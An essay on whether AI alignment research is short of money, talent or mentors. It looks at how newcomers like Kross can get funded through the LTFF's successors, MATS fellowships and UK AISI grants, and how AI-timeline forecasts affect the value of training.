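If 37.4% of applications had still met the standard, and the fund had paid only the best 60% of those, about 22% of applicants would have received money without a further wait. The actual figure was probably lower because the standard had risen. Even with a 10% chance of success, though, a two-hour application for $28,000 is worth $2,800 on average. Kross's lack of time and energy was therefore a poor reason not to apply, though it was a good reason for not having done months of research.

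Some time after November 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund published nine fictionalised examples of grant applications it had only just accepted or only just rejected. None was from a beginner who wanted money to study. The applicant for a six-month stipend of $60,000 had published at major machine-learning conferences and expanded a volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150. The applicant with the smallest request, $6,000 for weekend work on making language models easier to interpret, had published research and held a full-time industry job. The fund changed the details and didn't say which applicants had succeeded, so the list is a rough guide. It suggests that by then someone with Kross's record would have been competing for the last of the money against people who had already produced a good deal of work.

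### Where a newcomer can apply now

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in 2026, having made more than 820 grants since 2017. They totaled just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's departing head says that many other funders now make this kind of grant and that the managers have other work they consider more valuable. Legal trouble also contributed to the closure. Some of the grants the head was keenest on, including grants to individuals, took disproportionate time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund.

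The managers set aside about $2.8 million of what was left for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, and the rest, about $0.9 million, to help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds, the charity's grantmaking arm, runs the new fund with full-time staff. The fund's main aim is to get new organisations started, but individuals can apply at any time. Its grants will usually be below $150,000. Its first $1 million or so would pay for only about 35 trial grants of $28,000, but it hopes to raise much more. EA Funds has announced no standard rate of pay like the old 70%.

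Lightcone Commons belongs to the company that runs LessWrong. Evaluators rank the projects, each funder chooses which evaluators to follow, and funders who want to support the same project share the cost. The LTFF's managers expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with further rounds about every three months. By November 2026 the platform had announced the first round's grants and was taking new applications. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, individuals can apply from almost anywhere, though the staff find it nearly impossible to send money to Russia or India. Applicants describe what they are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, and give some practical details. They can keep editing their answers after submitting them.

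Applying is therefore still quick, and there may be more money than in the summer of 2023. But a newcomer who wants six months to study now applies to funders who are also considering whole organisations. One reader of the closing announcement added that, because the field is so small, many grant recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers.

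## Whether the field is short of money, talent or mentors

Whether funders should pay more newcomers like Kross depends on whether alignment research is short of money, talent or mentors. One way to tell is to ask what a little more of each would change. The field is short of money if one more dollar would pay for useful research that otherwise wouldn't happen. It is short of talent if one more capable applicant would lead to such research, and short of mentors if one more experienced supervisor would.

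Suppose a research institute has $1 million a year to spend on junior researchers, who each cost $100,000 a year. It has forty capable applicants and two senior researchers, who can each supervise three juniors. The institute can afford ten juniors but can supervise only six. Another $100,000 or another applicant would therefore add no juniors, but a third supervisor would add three. A fourth would add only one more, because the budget covers only ten.

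In this made-up institute only one thing is scarce at a time, but a whole field can be short of several at once. A rich AI company may lack supervisors while an independent theorist can't pay the rent. Money can also buy talent and mentoring, though slowly. It might pay a senior researcher to mentor one day a week, or keep a beginner in the field until they can mentor others. People who complain of a talent shortage may also have different kinds of talent in mind. A field can have hundreds of capable beginners looking for work and still need many more people who can run a project alone.

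### Kross's diagnosis

Kross discusses the field as a whole mostly in two other posts. One, published in 2022, the year before the essay, lists problems with alignment research. In it, Kross accepts that MIRI should hire the most competent people it can, but asks how anyone is supposed to become that competent. Kross writes that existing groups are small and selective, academia has problems of its own, and independent researchers depend on a patchwork of grants, which they can win only after long unpaid study.

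Kross says they and others were therefore taking odd career and financial risks, hoping to become secure enough to work on alignment full time. More cautious people might save for years, or modestly decide they weren't good enough. Kross thinks this is a bad way to select people for a field that needs caution.

That last step is doubtful. Someone can be reckless with their savings and careful with dangerous technology, and Kross gives no evidence that the two kinds of caution go together. But the complaint doesn't depend on this step, because unpaid study also keeps out people who have no savings, whatever their temperament.

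Kross wanted programmes outside universities that would pay people "with little legible evidence of their abilities" to study full time. The programmes would test applicants directly, perhaps with IQ tests, to select for abilities that can't be taught, and would then teach the other skills needed.

In the same list, Kross complains that MIRI rarely explains in detail what it tried and why it failed. If so, newcomers can't avoid the old mistakes just by reading, and need to talk to somebody who was there. Kross doesn't put it this way, but this would make each experienced mentor more valuable.

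The other post is about what a funder as rich as the US government could do for alignment. Kross thinks most researchers who take the danger seriously would say that the field lacks talent rather than money. But if useful work demands very rare ability, the field may need to spend much more on finding and training people, and the programmes that do this may be short of money. Kross compares the search for such people with basketball, where top teams check up on almost anyone over seven feet tall. Kross suggests, among other things, a permanent basic income for everyone who works only on alignment, a network of universities, and serious research into whether people can learn security mindset. Kross admits that the LTFF couldn't pay for anything so large, but thinks some of the ideas would work on a smaller scale.

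Kross is right that a talent shortage doesn't make money useless. How much more money would help depends on how reliably funding produces good researchers, and the basketball comparison overstates that. Scouts can measure height, but nobody knows which early measurement would identify a good alignment theorist.

### The case against funding everyone

Readers of the 2022 list told Kross that some of what Kross wanted already existed. One mentioned CEEALAR, a residence that gave people free housing and food, plus a moderate stipend. Another suggested SERI MATS and the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, and thought many funders would give small grants to people with few accomplishments. Kross hadn't yet heard of SERI MATS, but agreed that expanding both programs would probably help.

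That September, Kross added a link to an argument by Wentworth against simply funding unknown people. Supporters of the idea compare it to venture capital, where a few big successes pay for many failures. Wentworth (2022) points out in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* that this works only if the bets differ from one another. He guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI system to help align AI.

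Suppose a funder supports 100 newcomers, each with a 1% chance of a breakthrough. If their chances are independent, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If 75 of them share one idea that either works for all of them or for none, the funder has only 26 independent bets, and the chance falls to 23%. That figure is a little too low, because one person may succeed with an idea that another handled badly.

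Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, objected that these first ideas aren't bad but are whole research topics rather than solutions. Kross came to a similar view of their own work. At a conference, somebody had taken Kross through an exercise from Wentworth's training, in which you predict what Wentworth would say about your plan. Kross said this exercise and a chance meeting with Yudkowsky had turned them away from their bad ideas and towards studying the main problems.

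Wentworth's impression is that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful. He trained about a dozen people at MATS in the summer of 2022, mostly by getting them to look for flaws in their own plans, and thought this saved the typical participant about three years. At $56,000 a year, the rate in the earlier example of a trial grant, funding a dozen people for three years would cost about $2 million. Wentworth calls his estimates subjective and tentative, but even if the real saving was several times smaller, good mentoring would be worth a lot of money.

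One reader replied that newcomers would probably mature faster with a grant than with a day job, as Wentworth had. Wentworth thought he had done most of his maturing before his first grant. He said he did want to fund newcomers, but through a programme designed to get them past their first ideas, which is quite close to what Kross had asked for. David Manheim, another commenter, said that basically anyone "at all promising" who wanted to work on alignment full time was already getting a few months' funding. Somebody asked how he defined "at all promising", which is what Kross wanted the tests to establish.

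### What MATS can and can't take on

MATS now offers much of what Kross wanted in 2022. Its winter 2027 fellowship will pay $6,400 a month for 12 weeks and cover housing, meals and travel. It welcomes technical researchers without machine learning experience if they can show strong reasoning and research potential. Applicants write two long answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. MATS contacts referees only for some of those who reach the second stage.

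Far more people apply to MATS than it can take. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. A typical group of about 120 fellows would make the acceptance rate about 5.5%.

These rates don't show what the field is short of, because many of the extra applicants may have been unsuitable. A MATS representative said on LessWrong that mentors' ratings and scores on a coding test had risen, which suggests the programme now turns away people it would once have taken. A critic who hires for the company that runs LessWrong thought the ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted mainly machine-learning skill. The representative called this basically correct but thought the change was good.

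MATS doesn't seem to lack people willing to mentor. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. In summer 2023 it had four scholars for every mentor. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, it now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. Some mentors may share fellows, so each may supervise more people than this ratio suggests. Some of the rejected mentors may also not have been good enough. Still, money probably limits the programme more than the number of mentors does. SPAR, a similar programme that is remote, allows part-time work and pays no stipend, recently took about 300 people at once.

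Some evidence supports Kross's view that direct tests find people whom other methods miss. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares applicants who advanced because of a coding test with the 14 weakest who advanced in the usual way. Research groups shortlisted about 36% of the first set and almost none of the second. The numbers are small, and a coding test can't identify a good theorist.

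MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that applicants to the theory track get through most stages at higher rates than those doing experiments, partly because fewer people apply and they are more self-selected. But MATS has been moving towards mentors who run experiments. One applicant with no coding skills had great difficulty finding a mentor who would let them spend the time just thinking. A mentor in the same discussion had recently chosen people who would be happy to spend it that way, though he noted that fellows' careers gain most from projects that other people can easily assess.

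### Too few people to supervise beginners

After a fellowship, a researcher still needs a job or another grant. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Many talented beginners were entering the field, but technical organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise them. Even organisations with money limited their hiring and mostly chose people who needed little supervision, because a senior researcher can mentor only a few people well.

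Employers most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a reference from a colleague whose judgment they knew. They valued this above credentials, interviews and even publications. Such a reference would also help someone with ideas too dangerous to publish, since a supervisor can judge work that nobody else has seen. But it is harder to get than a degree or a public essay, because someone experienced first has to spend time with the candidate. Some employers told MATS that a three-month project was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision.

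MATS calls its findings a synthesis of impressions, and they are based on a small group it chose itself. It also trains beginners and asks for donations, so it has an interest in concluding that fellowships matter. Its finding that supervisors are scarce is more believable, because it gives donors a reason to doubt the value of training more beginners. Some of the larger employers didn't have this shortage; they had room for more people but couldn't get permission to hire them.

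The shortage of mentors may be easier to relieve than it looks, because a good student needs little of a mentor's time. Gretta Duleba, who had managed MIRI's communications team for about a year and a half, began full-time technical work on 1 January 2026. She had a strong background in computer science but lacked some of what she needed, so she spent the first part of the year mostly studying. Wentworth teaches her his theory of abstraction as a side project, and a few hours of his explanations give her about a week of material.

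If "a few" means three and a week is 40 hours, each hour of Wentworth's time supports about 13 hours of Duleba's. He could support four such students by teaching twelve hours a week. Most beginners would need more help than Duleba, who already had long technical experience. But she also plans to write up the parts of his thinking that he has never properly explained, and other people could then learn them without taking up his time.

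Duleba had a mentor and was still short of money. She was working independently and waiting to hear whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund would give her a grant. Kross had been in a somewhat similar position in 2023.

### Too few organisations

The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF, is based on a different theory. EA Funds expects AI fortunes to bring a great deal of new money into philanthropy, citing an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year, and thinks the field won't have enough organisations to spend its share. Fellowships, courses and study grants already help people enter the field, but there is much less help for people starting organisations. Whether a pilot project happens at all can depend on a first grant of $25,000.

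EA Funds was asking for donations when it made this argument, but the argument fits what employers told MATS. If existing organisations can't supervise more people, giving them more money won't create many jobs. New organisations could create more jobs if their founders can supervise beginners. Otherwise, they would compete for the same few senior researchers. A new organisation might also give a capable mid-career person their first chance to lead, which would eventually increase the number of senior people. MATS has adopted part of this approach by adding a track for founders in autumn 2026.

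Governments have tried bringing in people already senior in other fields. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, a fund it leads with money from governments, companies and charities. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. It had £27 million in total, an average of about £450,000 per project. Recipients include economists at Yale and MIT, and researchers at Stanford trying to make AI training more predictable.

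Very little of this would have helped Kross. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with a host organisation for the length of the grant, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The fund invited independent researchers to apply and said it would usually find them a host, but warned that career changers without evidence of past work were less likely to succeed. It would not pay for training because it expected teams to already have the necessary skills. *The Alignment Project* has since closed to applications, and UK AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

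The project may still help beginners indirectly. A professor with a large grant can hire and supervise junior researchers, so in this case funding also provides mentors. The quality of their mentoring depends on how quickly they learn alignment. Wentworth has noticed that philosophers make unusually fast progress, and he thinks his own earlier work on related problems saved him three or four years.

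Wentworth is much less hopeful about government money in general. In a LessWrong discussion he said he would rather the field had no funding than public funding, partly because the money would also speed up capabilities work. He also fears that it would attract many people with useless projects, who would soon outnumber everyone else and decide what counted as success. Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the clinical trials that cancer researchers can use to check whether they are making progress.

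One critic answered that France pays for an unusual number of permanent academic posts and has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals. This is good evidence that public money can support abstract research, but weaker evidence about alignment. Mathematicians can check a proof, while an alignment paper may contain correct mathematics that doesn't apply to any real AI system. Wentworth's argument is strongest for the theoretical work that he and Kross prefer, because researchers who can test their methods by experiment should find it easier to tell good projects from bad ones.

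### Training for work that AI may take over

AI is also changing which people the field needs. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years. Some teams at leading AI companies already had AI agents building whole features of a program. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it. Employers therefore expected to put more value on research taste and the ability to direct and check AI systems.

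Most of the technical organisations also expected people who invent new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine experiments. Kross wanted to invent new directions. But MATS hadn't formally checked how well its previous report, from 2024, had predicted demand. And beginners usually develop research taste by doing the junior work that employers expect to hand over to AI.

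Some forecasters expect even the best researchers to lose their advantage over AI soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

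They made the change mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues attribute a speedup of about 1.7 times to AI itself. METR's range for the total speedup is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the group's simple projections have the new kind of AI arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

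The winter 2027 MATS fellowship ends on 10 April 2027. According to MATS, about 75% of fellows then continue for another six to twelve months with full funding, which means they would finish between October 2027 and April 2028. If AI overtakes the best human researchers at the end of 2027, someone on the shorter extension would have less than three months to use their training, and someone on the longer one would still be training. Wentworth's faster route to useful work takes about two years, so it would also end too late.

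The training could still be a reasonable bet. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 60% chance that human research stops mattering by the end of 2027, and otherwise expects ten useful years after training. On average, they would get four years of useful work for a little over one year of preparation. A long pause in AI development, which Lifland and colleagues urge, would improve those odds.

Counting years this way treats them all as equally important. If AI arrives in 2027, a month of good alignment work before then may matter more than a year in a slower world, and only people who can already contribute will be able to do it. Newcomers who take the short forecast seriously therefore have reason to prefer training that produces something useful along the way, as Duleba's write-ups might. They may also do more good by using a skill they already have.
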